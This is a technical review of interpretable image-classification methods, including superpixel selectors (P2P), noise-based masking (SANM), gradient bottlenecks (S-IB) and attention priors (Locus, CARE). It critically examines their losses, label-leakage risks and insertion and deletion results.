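The inversion test on BAM is also less clear-cut than the accuracy suggests. The inverted mask reaches 89.58% on BAM Object, slightly more than COMET's normal mask. But 28% of the pixels it highlights lie on the object, and since it highlights a fifth of the image, these pixels cover about a quarter of the object. The evenly spaced mask highlights only a fifth of the object and still reaches 87.56%. The classifier may therefore have recognised the object largely from the highlighted pixels rather than the dimmed ones.

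### What the selector can pass on

In a summary for general readers, Vandenhirtz and Vogt write that a user of P2P "knows which parts of the image were used to make a prediction". This is true of the classifier, which receives only the kept regions. But the selector processes the entire image, and its choice of regions can carry information about the parts it hides.

P2P can leak labels because the selector and the classifier train together on the correct labels, and the shape of the black area remains visible to the classifier. The selector could therefore encode the label in its choice of regions. Two superpixels out of 100 are enough for such a code, as are two squares of a grid, although superpixels would be less convenient because they differ between images. Deletion and insertion cannot detect the code, because removing a region removes both its pixels and its contribution to the shape.

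Several features of the design make a code less likely. The penalty disappears below the budget, so shrinking the mask further to one informative region doesn't reduce it. During training, the budget also varies at random up to the whole image, so the classifier has many chances to learn from real evidence. On BAM Object, 83% of the mask lies on the object, while a code could use any region. This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Vandenhirtz and Vogt discuss REAL-X and the sequential selector of Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, both designed to prevent leakage, but they don't test P2P for it. A simple test would be to apply the same mask to an unrelated image and check whether the classifier still predicts the original label.

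### Would square patches do as well?

Vandenhirtz and Vogt reject square patches because they don't depend on the content of the image. This is an argument about what people find meaningful, and the paper contains no version of P2P with squares to support it with results. They did replace SLIC with a version of Watershed, another segmentation algorithm, set to produce about as many segments:

| Dataset | SLIC, accuracy / localisation | Watershed, accuracy / localisation |
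|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 94.42 / 69.25 | 93.95 / 67.70 |
| COCO-10 | 89.53 / 47.01 | 90.05 / 46.95 |

The results barely changed, so P2P doesn't depend on one particular algorithm. But both algorithms follow the content of the image, so the comparison doesn't show whether following the content matters. In preliminary experiments, SLIC's settings also had little effect as long as there were more than 20 segments. One of those settings determines how closely the superpixels resemble a regular grid. If the experiments covered a wide range of that setting, they would suggest that squares might do nearly as well, but the paper gives no figures for these experiments.

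The missing comparison with a fixed grid would be easy to run. A 10 × 10 grid has as many units as P2P's segmentation, each with about the same area, and the selector, classifier, penalty and stopping rule could all stay the same. P2P's lead over InfoMask and COMET does not show whether superpixels caused the improvement, because those methods differ from P2P in at least two ways. They use pixels, and their masks are continuous.

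Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) aims for explanations that preserve the classifier's prediction with a chosen confidence, and finds that superpixels meet that target more consistently than pixels. With a target of 95% and gradient-based saliency maps, explanations of dog and cat photographs preserved the prediction in 96.3% of cases with superpixels and 91.3% with pixels. This again supports grouping pixels, but the paper does not compare superpixels with squares. *PatchGen* (2026) learns a mask over square patches. Like P2P, it does not fix the share of the image to keep, so it can keep every patch when the whole image is relevant, as in a tissue sample filled by a tumour. However, its masks are soft, so comparing it directly with P2P would change both the shape of the units and the type of mask. *When Superpixels Fail on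 Documents* (2026) varies the segmentation of document images, but it does so within LIME, which explains a classifier that is already trained and cannot adapt to the regions.

The claim that P2P is the first instance-wise selector with regions that depend on the image also needs some qualification. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe a 2017 system by Fan that trained a superpixel mask together with a classifier, and they criticise it because superpixels might miss fine details. *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* learns groups of redundant features that can differ between samples, whereas P2P learns only which regions to keep. Like LIME, P2P cannot correct a bad segmentation, and raising the budget only adds regions without changing their borders. Vandenhirtz and Vogt suggest using expert knowledge to choose a better segmentation where it exists, provided that the segments are small enough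 and quick to compute.

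## Replacing the background with noise: Spatial Attention Noise Masking

P2P blacks out whole superpixels. Spatial Attention Noise Masking (SANM), the method of Formby and colleagues, works with single pixels and soft mask values, and it fills the gaps with noise. It has no segments to hold a mask together, so the training loss alone has to make the masks small and readable. For each training image, the system takes these steps:

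1. A U-Net, a network that condenses an image and expands it again with shortcuts that preserve fine detail, gives every pixel a mask value m between 0 and 1.
2. The system draws Gaussian noise and scales it to the mean and standard deviation of that image.
3. It blends the two, m · x + (1 − m) · noise.
4. A ResNet-18 classifies the blend and then, with the same weights, the full image.
5. Five loss terms with equal weights update both networks:

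L = L_masked + L_full + L_sparsity + L_smoothness + L_consistency.

L_masked and L_full are the ordinary classification losses for the two predictions. The other three terms shape the mask.

### What the noise hides

Formby and colleagues use noise because black areas would make the masked images very different from ordinary ones. The noise matches the photograph's brightness and contrast, but not its structure. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.89 between directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10, whereas the correlation is zero in noise drawn independently for each pixel.

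This difference makes half-masked areas easier to recognise than they look. At m = 0.5, image and noise contribute equally to each pixel. If a network averages a block of 4 × 4 pixels, the noise shrinks to a quarter of its strength, while the image changes little because neighbouring image pixels are similar. Convolutional networks can easily learn to average this way. A mask value of 0.5 therefore removes fine detail but may leave large shapes intact.

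The noise also gives the classifier a little information about the pixels it replaces, because its mean and standard deviation come from the whole image. If the mask hides a snowfield, the snow still makes the noise brighter. Formby and colleagues report no version with black or blurred filling, so the benefit of using noise instead remains untested.

### Dimming and the Beta distribution

A mask that keeps 29% of the pixels and drops the rest has the same L1 penalty as one that dims every pixel to 29% of its value. The dimming mask can preserve the prediction well because the classifier can average away much of the noise.

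Replacing L1 with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does not solve this by itself. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) describes gates that switch parts of a network on and off, with a KL penalty that held their average near 0.1. The gates were supposed to open fully about a tenth of the time, but their values tended to stay around 0.1 instead. A penalty on the average is the same for both patterns, whether it uses L1 or KL.

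SANM compares the spread of the mask values as well as their average. Its target is a Beta distribution, whose density over values x from 0 to 1 is proportional to

x^(α−1) · (1 − x)^(β−1).

If α and β are both below 1, both exponents are negative, so the density rises steeply towards 0 and 1. SANM uses α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, which puts 51% of the values below 0.1 and 10% above 0.9. The other 39% lie in between, so even a mask that matches the target perfectly is far from Boolean.

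To compare a mask with the target, SANM computes the mean μ and variance s² of its values and fits a Beta distribution to them:

k = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1, α = kμ, β = k(1 − μ).

The sparsity loss is the KL divergence from the fitted distribution to the target. The following values, worked out from these formulas, are for four masks that an L1 penalty would treat as equal:

| Mask values | Mean | Standard deviation | Sparsity loss in nats |
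|---|---|---|---|
| Almost even dimming | 0.29 | 0.05 | 2.16 |
| Moderate spread | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Same as the target | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Almost Boolean | 0.29 | 0.44 | 6.62 |

The loss penalises uniform dimming, and more heavily as the mask becomes flatter. But it penalises an almost Boolean mask three times as much, and it grows without limit as the mask approaches pure 0s and 1s. The term therefore pushes mask values apart up to a point and then holds them there. This fits the soft edges that Formby and colleagues wanted, but makes it harder to tell which pixels the mask has removed.

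Because the fit uses only the mean and variance, the sparsity loss also fails to penalize some dimming. A mask that keeps 19% of the pixels at full strength and lets the other 81% through at 12% strength has the same mean and variance as the target, so its sparsity loss is zero even though it removes no pixel completely.

In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) explain an already trained classifier using a mask with three separate penalties: L1 limits its area, a second penalty pushes its values to 0 or 1, and total variation keeps the region compact. This allows a fully Boolean mask but requires balancing the penalties. SANM's Beta term sets size and contrast together, using two numbers that are harder to interpret than a share of the image.

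Formby and colleagues believe they are the first to use a KL divergence with a Beta target for mask sparsity, but Bejnordi, Blankevoort and Welling (2019) had already pushed a network's gates towards a Beta(0.6, 0.4) distribution in *Batch-Shaping for Learning Conditional Channel Gated Networks*. They compared cumulative distributions using the sorted gate values, so their loss depends on the full shape of the distribution, not just its mean and variance. They also applied the loss to each gate across a batch of images, which encourages the gate to open for some images and close for others. SANM applies its target to the pixels of each image separately and, unlike P2P's budget, the target is the same for every image.

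### A target of 29% and masks of about 50%

The target distribution, Beta(0.2, 0.5), has a mean of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, but Formby and colleagues report an average mask intensity of about 50% in the ImageNet insertion test. The trained masks therefore let through about 1.75 times as much as they would at the target mean.

The small sparsity loss makes this plausible. A mask with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35 has a sparsity loss of only 0.27 nats. A classifier that gives the right label a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and SANM counts that kind of loss twice, once for each prediction. Letting more of the image through can easily reduce the masked classification loss and the consistency loss by more than it adds to the sparsity loss. The other terms can therefore override the target set by the Beta parameters, so a user who wants masks of 29% cannot get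 them by setting that target alone.

The gap also affects how to read the accuracy figures, which were measured with masks that pass about half of the image, some of it as dimmed pixels. Formby and colleagues observe that their masks often include areas that Grad-CAM and other methods leave out. They attribute this to the U-Net drawing its mask before any class is known, while the other methods' maps explain one particular class. Masks larger than intended would also produce this pattern.

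### Smoothness and consistency

The smoothness term is a form of total variation. It averages the squared differences between vertical neighbours in the mask, does the same for horizontal neighbours, and adds the two averages. The term closes the loophole that Vandenhirtz and Vogt demonstrated with evenly spaced pixels. A mask that keeps every second pixel in each direction has a smoothness loss of 1.0, while a sharp-edged square of 100 × 100 pixels in a 224 × 224 image scores 0.008.

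But the loss is the same wherever the square lies, and it doesn't preserve sharp borders as well as Formby and colleagues suggest. Because it squares the differences between neighboring pixels, it is lower for soft borders. A jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while a ramp of four steps of 0.25 adds only 0.25. With absolute differences, as in the usual form of total variation, both would add 1.

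Consistency is the semantic part of the loss. For embeddings z_m of the masked image and z_u of the full image, each a list of d numbers, it is

L_consistency = (1/d) · Σ (z_m,i − z_u,i)².

If the mask removes the evidence the network uses to recognise a locomotive, the embedding changes and the loss rises. This loss term therefore favours masks that keep whatever the network encodes, which may be the tracks instead of the engine. It can also fall without any improvement in the mask. Because the two networks train together, the classifier can learn to ignore what the mask tends to remove, which brings the embeddings of the full and masked images closer together.

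### Accuracy, with and without the mask

Formby and colleagues tested SANM on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, on ImageNet and on three parts of RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | SANM, full image | SANM, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
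| Lung CT | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Brain MRI | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.80 | 95.80 | 95.24 |

The mask reduces accuracy by 8.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.2 on ImageNet. Formby and colleagues suggest that the drop shrinks as datasets and images get larger. CIFAR-100 images measure only 32 × 32 pixels, so fewer neighbouring pixels can make up for a missing one.

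The small loss of 2.2 points doesn't show that the mask selects the correct half of the image, because a different classifier lost only about 0.5 points with Vandenhirtz and Vogt's evenly spaced masks.

On ultrasound, the masked classifier is almost as accurate as the ordinary one, but the mask explains very little. An ultrasound scan fills only part of the frame, and the rest is black. The sparsity term includes every pixel in the frame, so the U-Net can meet much of its target by giving the black area low values and still keep the central part of the scan. For example, if black covered 71% of the frame, a mask that kept the entire scan and nothing else would have exactly the target mean.

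Formby and colleagues recognise this failure and conclude that the target may need tuning for each task. They add that an easy task may give the U-Net too weak a training signal to find the important features. Measuring sparsity only inside the scan would address the first problem. It would not help where the evidence is a texture or a diffuse pattern, and they acknowledge that the preference for compact objects is unsuitable in those cases.

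### Removing one loss at a time

The ablation study on CIFAR-100 shows what each term contributes. The last column is the area under the insertion curve, in per cent:

| Version | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, masked image | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 73.81 | 67.19 | 61.06 |
| No sparsity | 74.92 | 74.92 | 27.35 |
| No smoothness | 74.60 | 67.33 | 58.88 |
| No consistency | 72.98 | 65.26 | 59.16 |
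| No masked classification loss | 72.63 | 61.26 | 58.61 |
| Only the two classification losses | 75.00 | 75.03 | 27.81 |

Without the sparsity term, the masks become almost uniformly white, so masked accuracy rises to match full-image accuracy. The insertion score falls by more than half because a white mask does not rank the pixels. This confirms that the classification losses alone do not train the U-Net to remove anything.

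Formby and colleagues' figures support their claim that smoothness improves masks, but not their claim that it improves accuracy. Removing the smoothness term lowers the insertion score by 2.2, but raises accuracy by 0.8 points on full images and 0.1 on masked ones. The 0.1 difference is too small to be meaningful, because the paper gives the complete system's masked accuracy as 67.19% in this experiment and 67.04% in its main comparison, and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

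Removing the consistency term lowers masked accuracy by 1.9 points but hardly changes how the masks look. The term therefore seems to help the classifier classify masked images more than it helps the U-Net select meaningful regions. Without the masked classification loss, the classifier still reaches 61.26% accuracy on masked images, although no remaining loss directly trains it to label them.

The study doesn't test a version with L1 in place of the Beta term, the comparison that matters most for the method's main innovation. The argument about dimming is sound, but the experiments don't show how much dimming L1 would cause in SANM, where the smoothness and consistency terms also act on the mask.

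### Insertion, deletion and new backgrounds

To find out whether the masks also explain predictions on full images, Formby and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on 500 ImageNet images. They ranked the pixels by mask value, divided them into 50 equal groups and added or removed one group at a time, with matched noise in the gaps. For comparison, they ranked the pixels by occlusion scores from the same classifier:

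| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SANM | 57.46 | 16.01 |
| Occlusion | 57.20 | 18.66 |

The insertion scores are practically equal. Occlusion's curves are steeper at first, so it is better at finding the few pixels that matter most. SANM overtakes it after about 20% of the pixels, and in the insertion test occlusion moves ahead again after about 60%.

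SANM's lead of 2.65 points in deletion is clearer, but the test may favour it. The classifier was trained on images in which noise covers the areas with low mask values. Deletion in mask order puts noise on the areas with high values, a pattern that was rare in training, so some of the drop in probability could come from the unfamiliar pattern. The test also compares SANM only with Occlusion. Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients appear only in the side-by-side pictures.

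The insertion curve levels off after about half of the pixels and then rises a little over the last 20%. Formby and colleagues found this late rise mostly in images that the classifier got wrong. The last pixels inserted, which have the lowest mask values, often formed contours around the main objects, and the researchers suspect that restoring the transition between object and background causes the rise. Because these pixels influenced the mistaken predictions, the mask is least reliable for explaining the full-image classifier's errors.

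A further experiment placed ImageNet objects on ten new backgrounds, such as a beach, a forest and a city. The ordinary ResNet-18 reached 57.23% accuracy, while SANM reached 57.31% on full images and 59.97% on masked ones. Without the mask, the SANM weights gain almost nothing over the ordinary network, so the 2.7-point gain must come from the mask removing some misleading background, not from training with noise. Accuracy is still 8 points below the 68.02% on the original photographs. In one example, the ordinary network classified a jay on a beach as a sea lion, while SANM classified it correctly.

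Masking brought no comparable benefit on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 difficult photographs of objects in misleading surroundings. Accuracy was 2.09% with masking, against 1.98% for the ordinary network. The difference is about eight images, too few to support a claim of greater robustness.

### Which prediction the mask explains

Formby and colleagues call the highlighted region causally sufficient, meaning that the classifier can produce its prediction from that region alone. For the masked prediction, this holds by construction, since the classifier receives only the blend of image and noise. However, the entire blend is sufficient, including the dimmed pixels and the noise, whereas a reader looking at the mask will assume that the bright part is enough. Testing that assumption would require keeping the pixels above some threshold, replacing the others entirely with noise and classifying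 the result. The paper reports no such test, and hardening a soft mask can ruin a classifier, as it did when Baumhauer and colleagues tried L2X on squares of the image.

The guarantee doesn't cover the prediction from the full image. Formby and colleagues propose comparing the two predictions. If they differ, something outside the region influenced the full-image prediction, which is a useful warning to examine the case more closely. But the predictions can agree even when the full-image prediction relies on something outside the region. If the mask keeps the engine of the locomotive and removes the tracks, for example, the classifier may recognise the engine in the masked image but rely on the tracks in the full one, and answer "locomotive" both times.

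The experiment with new backgrounds suggests that such differences occur. Masked accuracy was 2.66 points higher than full-image accuracy, so in at least 2.66% of the pictures, information outside the mask changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one. The consistency loss discourages the two passes from using different evidence but cannot prevent it. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes a more direct link, a loss that makes the classifier's own explanation of its prediction match the learned mask.

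### Whether the mask can reveal the label

Joint training allows label leakage in SANM. The U-Net could encode the label in the position of a smooth patch, because moving the patch barely changes the smoothness term and does not change the sparsity term.

The noise hides such a code only if the classifier cannot distinguish it from the photograph. Ellinson and colleagues' guarantee against leakage requires this, and Gaussian noise that is uncorrelated between neighbouring pixels doesn't meet the requirement. Rong and colleagues trained a network of three convolutional layers to find the filled-in pixels in CIFAR-10 images, and it made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a constant value. Nobody has reported the same test for SANM's noise, but its grain should be easy to recognise on any smooth surface.

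Masks can reveal an image's class even when no selector has learned to encode it in them. Rong and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 only Boolean masks derived from post hoc explanations of CIFAR-10 images. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. A mask that follows an object shows its outline, which is often enough to identify the object.

Two features of SANM discourage a code. The same classifier must also label full images, which contain no noise pattern, and the consistency loss penalizes differences between the embeddings of full and noise-masked images. But a network that can detect noise can learn a separate rule for noisy images. Jethani and colleagues found signs of leakage in jointly trained chest X-ray systems that, like SANM, used a U-Net as the selector.

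Formby and colleagues report no test for leakage, and their other results cannot replace one. In the experiment with new backgrounds, the U-Net itself could have recognised the jay and encoded the answer in the mask. Insertion cannot detect such a code any better here than in P2P. Placing a mask over an unrelated image would test for leakage, as would the evaluator of Jethani and colleagues if it were trained with the same noise in the masked areas.

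## Training classifiers to rely on compact or anatomical regions

SANM and P2P hide part of the image from the classifier. Other methods show the classifier the whole image, both in training and in use, and add training-loss terms meant to change which parts it relies on. An ordinary attribution map, such as one from Grad-CAM, should then become more compact or fit the object better. Because the classifier can still see everything, a better map does not guarantee that it has stopped using the image outside the highlighted region.

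### S-IB: a mask from the classifier's own gradients

Shu, Luo and Meng (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition*, present S-IB, which needs only image labels. It starts from the Jacobian, a table of how much each class probability would change if each pixel value rose slightly. For 200 classes and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the table has about 30 million entries. A vector-Jacobian product (VJP) gives each class a weight and adds up the weighted rows, which leaves one number per pixel value. One backward pass computes it without writing out the table. S-IB uses the class probabilities p as the weights:

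R(x) = J(x)ᵀ p(x).

Suppose the classifier gives "locomotive" 0.9 and "bus" 0.1, and brightening a pixel by one unit would raise the first and lower the second by 0.02 each. That pixel's value in R is 0.9 · 0.02 − 0.1 · 0.02 = 0.016. Large values, positive or negative, mark pixels where a small change would make the prediction more or less certain.

S-IB turns R into a mask M in five steps:

1. Average R over the three colour channels and take the absolute value.
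2. Rescale the result so that its 5th percentile becomes 0 and its 95th becomes 1.
3. Apply a soft threshold at the 80th percentile.
4. Average over windows of 31 × 31 pixels, which joins scattered pixels into patches.
5. Apply the soft threshold again.

A value exactly at the threshold becomes 0.5, and a value 0.1 below it becomes 0.27, so a nearly flat map produces a nearly flat mask. The mask then splits both R and the image X into a foreground part, multiplied by M, and a background part, multiplied by 1 − M. The loss is

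L = L_class + 1000 · exp(V_bg) + 0.01 · exp(−D_fg).

V_bg is the variance of the background part of R within each image, averaged over the batch. It penalises sensitivity that varies from one background pixel to the next. D_fg measures alignment across the batch and is high if images with similar foregrounds also have similar foreground sensitivities.

The foreground is wherever the classifier is already most sensitive, and neither term refers to the object. If the classifier recognises locomotives by their tracks, S-IB treats the tracks as foreground and may strengthen that reliance.

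### HSIC and mutual information

D_fg is an estimate of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

D_fg = tr(KHLH) / (B − 1)².

For a batch of B images, K holds the dot products between the foreground sensitivities of every pair of images, L holds the same for the foreground pixels, and H subtracts the averages. Because K and L use dot products, the result equals the sum of the squared covariances between every sensitivity value and every pixel value.

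Covariance captures only linear relationships. If a pixel value is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the sensitivity is its square, the covariance and this form of HSIC are both zero, even though the pixel value completely determines the sensitivity and the two share 0.92 bits of mutual information. The first version of the paper treated HSIC as a stand-in for mutual information. In the latest version, a graph is still labelled "MI", but Shu and colleagues state that its curves show HSIC.

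This considerably weakens the bottleneck interpretation. HSIC does not measure information in bits, and the foreground term rewards dependence on the image, which a bottleneck would penalise. Part of that dependence can arise because S-IB multiplies both the sensitivities and the pixels by the same mask.

The background term has a firmer link to information, but only if someone adds noise. With d for the number of values and σ² for the variance of Gaussian noise N, Shu and colleagues prove

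I(X_bg; R′_bg + N) ≤ (d − 1) · E[V_bg] / (2σ²),

where R′_bg is the background sensitivity minus its average. The noise exists only in the proof. Dividing R′_bg by ten lowers the bound a hundredfold, yet without noise anyone could multiply by ten and recover every value. Lower variance therefore doesn't mean that the sensitivities themselves carry less information. Shu and colleagues now call S-IB an optimisation bias rather than a classical information bottleneck.

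### When the sensitivities retain the prediction

The theorem behind S-IB says that the sensitivities in a set of pixels can retain everything the class probabilities say about the label. It needs the following conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear before its final softmax, and all the images considered lie within one linear piece.
- The set of pixels is the same for all of them.
- Small differences in the probabilities produce distinguishable differences in the sensitivities of those pixels.
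- The network's probabilities are the true ones.

If only the last condition fails, the information lost is at most the average KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which the experiments do not measure. Vision transformers with smooth activation functions break the first condition, and the learned mask breaks the second because it changes with the image.

Shu and colleagues tested part of the third condition on 500 images from each of three datasets. The relevant gradient matrix had full rank for 80% of the images on CUB, 95% on Stanford Dogs and 100% on Oxford-IIIT Pet. Full rank is more than the proof requires, so these results are reasonable support for that part of the condition.

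Even if every condition were met, the theorem would show only that someone could reconstruct the prediction from the sensitivities in the chosen region, not that the classifier relies on that region. A patch of background with sufficiently varied gradients could also allow this reconstruction.

### Higher insertion, but often worse deletion

Shu and colleagues trained four networks on five datasets with and without S-IB. Top-1 accuracy rose in all 20 pairs, by 0.3 to 2.5 points and by 0.9 on average. They also compared six explanation methods and R itself. For ResNet-50, the average changes over these seven maps were:

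| Dataset | Pixels the mask keeps | Insertion (points) | Overlap with object (points) | Maps with better deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 16.3% | +10.8 | +0.24 | 3 of 7 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 87.3% | +4.9 | +0.78 | 0 of 7 |
| Stanford Dogs | 56.4% | +1.0 | +0.41 | 7 of 7 |

The maps' overlap with the object rose only slightly, by about one point for Grad-CAM and its relatives and by 0.03 or less for maps based only on gradients. Insertion scores improved most on CUB, where overlap improved least, so better overlap cannot be the main reason for the higher scores.

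Average insertion improved in all 12 combinations of a network with one of these three datasets, but average deletion got worse in nine. For DenseNet-121 on Stanford Dogs, insertion rose from 51.5 to 65.6, while deletion rose from 7.5 to 13.3. Both scores would rise if the classifier had become more confident on incomplete images, regardless of which pixels they contained. Inserting pixels in random order would test this, but Shu and colleagues don't report such a test.

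The loss itself could encourage such confidence, because a network can lower V_bg by making its predictions more certain. With two classes and p for the probability of the first, a pixel's value in R is proportional to (2p − 1) · p · (1 − p), which approaches zero as the prediction becomes certain. If a network multiplies its final scores by 3.14, a probability of 90% becomes 99.9%, and every value in R shrinks by a factor of 23. V_bg then falls about 530-fold, although the classifier relies on each pixel in the same proportion as before. The foreground term does little to prevent this because S-IB normalises the values before computing HSIC. It is unknown whether the trained networks lowered the loss this way. Doing so would not by itself explain why average insertion and deletion both improved with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

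A control experiment with ResNet-50 on CUB separates some of the causes. Average insertion was 48.5 without S-IB, 53.4 with only the background term, 55.8 with only the foreground term and 59.2 with both. With a random mask it was 51.7, so about 30% of the gain did not depend on where the foreground was. The foreground term adds at most 0.01 to the loss, so its 7.3-point gain is surprising. A small term can have steep gradients, but the results are only point estimates, and ruling out chance would require repeated training runs.

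S-IB adds nothing to the cost of a prediction, but training takes about 2.4 times as long and twice the memory.

### Locus: attention inside and outside an organ

In medical imaging, experts often know which organ should matter. Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, use this knowledge in a method called Locus. A frozen segmentation network, Medical SAM3, receives a text prompt such as "lungs" and outlines the organ in every training image. Locus then averages the classifier's Grad-CAM values A separately inside and outside the outline M:

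A_in = Σ MᵢAᵢ / Σ Mᵢ, A_out = Σ (1 − Mᵢ)Aᵢ / Σ (1 − Mᵢ).

The training loss is

L = L_class + λ · max(0, A_out − A_in),

with λ rising to 0.1 after a few passes through the data. The penalty applies only if the average outside is higher. Suppose the organ covers 10 of 49 cells, with an average of 0.5 inside and 0.3 outside. The penalty is zero, although 70% of the total heat lies outside the organ. Hossain and colleagues chose this lenient form so that the classifier could still use surroundings that matter for the diagnosis. It also tolerates rough outlines.

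Locus produces its outlines partly by dividing the image into a fixed grid of equal patches, prompting the segmentation network on each patch and combining the results. It does this because the network often marks only one lung when given a whole chest X-ray. The grid recovers the second lung and more of the fine retinal vessels, but it can break the outline of a skin lesion into pieces.

The table shows accuracy with ResNet, in per cent. "Organ only" is a classifier trained on images with everything outside the outline blacked out, and MGA is an earlier method that matches Grad-CAM to outlines drawn by radiologists:

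| Dataset | Ordinary training | Organ only | MGA | Locus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 84.0 | 76.9 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| Pneumonia in children (PneumoniaMNIST) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 92.2 |
| Bone tumours (BTXRD) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| Tissue samples (PanNuke) | 76.5 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| Chest X-rays (ChestX-ray8) | 80.6 | 81.5 | 79.7 | 88.3 |
| Heart MRI (private dataset) | 76.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 83.2 |

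Counting the results with EfficientNet and DenseNet, Locus was the most accurate method in 17 of 18 comparisons. But these gains don't show that the classifier relies on the organ. On skin lesions, Locus beat the organ-only classifier by nearly 10 points, whereas they should have performed about equally if Locus had confined the classifier to the lesion. Either the Locus classifier still uses the surrounding skin, or poor outlines and black areas made the organ-only classifier less accurate.

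The evidence that the maps improved consists of example pictures, not measurements of overlap. With ResNet, the ordinary classifier's maps on breast ultrasound and chest X-rays already looked much like those of Locus. Yet Locus gained 7.6 points with ResNet on ChestX-ray8, a different set of chest X-rays, so accuracy may have improved for reasons other than a shift of attention.

Locus also lost less accuracy when Hossain and colleagues blurred chest X-rays, added noise, or changed the brightness or contrast. They suggest this is because it relies less on fragile background features, but these changes affect the lungs as much as the background.

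Hossain and colleagues' test of λ on breast ultrasound is too small to interpret. Accuracy was 86.73% without the penalty, 87.76% with λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 85.71% at 0.3. These percentages match 85, 86 and 84 correct answers out of 98. They attribute the dip at 0.3 to an over-constrained classifier, but the difference appears to be one or two images.

### CARE: separate and narrow attention heads

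*CARE* (Wen, Shao and Lei, 2026) regulates the shape of attention without marking any organ or object. It builds on Prompt-CAM, which adds one learned token per class to a frozen vision transformer. Each token collects information from the image patches through several attention heads, and the network uses this information to compute the class score. The heads' attention maps serve as the explanation. CARE adds two terms for the correct class.

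The diversity term is the average cosine similarity between the maps a_r of different heads:

L_div = average of (a_r · a_s) / (‖a_r‖ ‖a_s‖) over all pairs r ≠ s.

It is 1 if all heads have the same map and 0 if no two share a patch. The entropy term takes the four heads with the highest peaks and averages

−Σ a_m ln a_m / ln M,

where a_m is the share of attention on patch m and M is here the number of patches. With 256 patches, an even map scores 1, a map spread evenly over 16 patches scores 0.5, and a map on a single patch scores 0. The weights are 0.05 for diversity and 0.01 for entropy, so the two terms add at most 0.06 to the loss. Both are indifferent to what the patches show. A head on the bird's beak and another on the water beside it score as well as two heads on different parts of the bird.

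CARE also trains a teacher that reads three intermediate layers of the transformer, and the classifier learns to imitate the teacher's relative class scores. CARE drops the teacher after training. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Dataset | Linear classifier on the same transformer | Prompt-CAM | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 89.6 | 74.1 | 78.5 |
| Stanford Dogs | 87.3 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 96.2 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
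| Stanford Cars | 88.2 | 84.3 | 87.1 |

Nearly all of the gain on CUB comes from the teacher. Accuracy was 78.3% with the teacher but no attention terms, and 73.4% with the attention terms but no teacher, which is below Prompt-CAM.

CARE improved insertion from 0.79 to 0.86 on Oxford-IIIT Pet and from 0.68 to 0.83 on Stanford Dogs. Deletion improved only from 0.40 to 0.39 on Pet and from 0.31 to 0.29 on Dogs, and it got slightly worse on CUB. The attention terms alone also raised insertion on CUB, which is the best evidence that they help the explanation. On the other datasets, the teacher may account for the improvement.

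### For and against a segmentation prior

The best argument for a segmentation prior is that it supplies information the labels lack. If every training photograph of a locomotive also shows tracks, the network can't learn from the labels which of the two to recognise, but it can learn this from an outline around the locomotive. *CAMAL* (2026) uses such outlines more forcefully than Locus. It rewards attention inside the outline and penalises attention outside it, and continues to do so even after the average attention is higher inside.

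The objection to these losses is that they reward the classifier for its map, and a classifier can change its map without changing which parts of the image it uses. Because Grad-CAM computes the map from a late layer, Locus can move that layer's activity onto the lungs while the activity still carries information from the rest of the X-ray.

A gradient has a different weakness, because it measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a unit that detects tracks outputs 1/(1 + e^(−10b)), where b is 1 if tracks are present and 0 if not. When tracks are present, the output is 0.99995 and its slope is below 0.0005, so a penalty on that slope is almost zero. Covering the tracks would still cut the output to 0.5.

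In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers' attention weights to match words that people had highlighted. This improved the match without hurting classification on hate speech and restaurant reviews. They measured plausibility, not faithfulness, so the better match doesn't show whether the classifiers had begun to use those words. They also tried an entropy penalty, but when it was too strong, attention in one example collapsed onto "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other.

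*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tests whether classifiers with better saliency maps generalise better. In its artificial images, the label depends on whether there are one or two crosses, but a box in one corner also reveals it. In the test images, the box is in the opposite corner, so a classifier that relies on the box gets them all wrong, as the ordinary classifier did.

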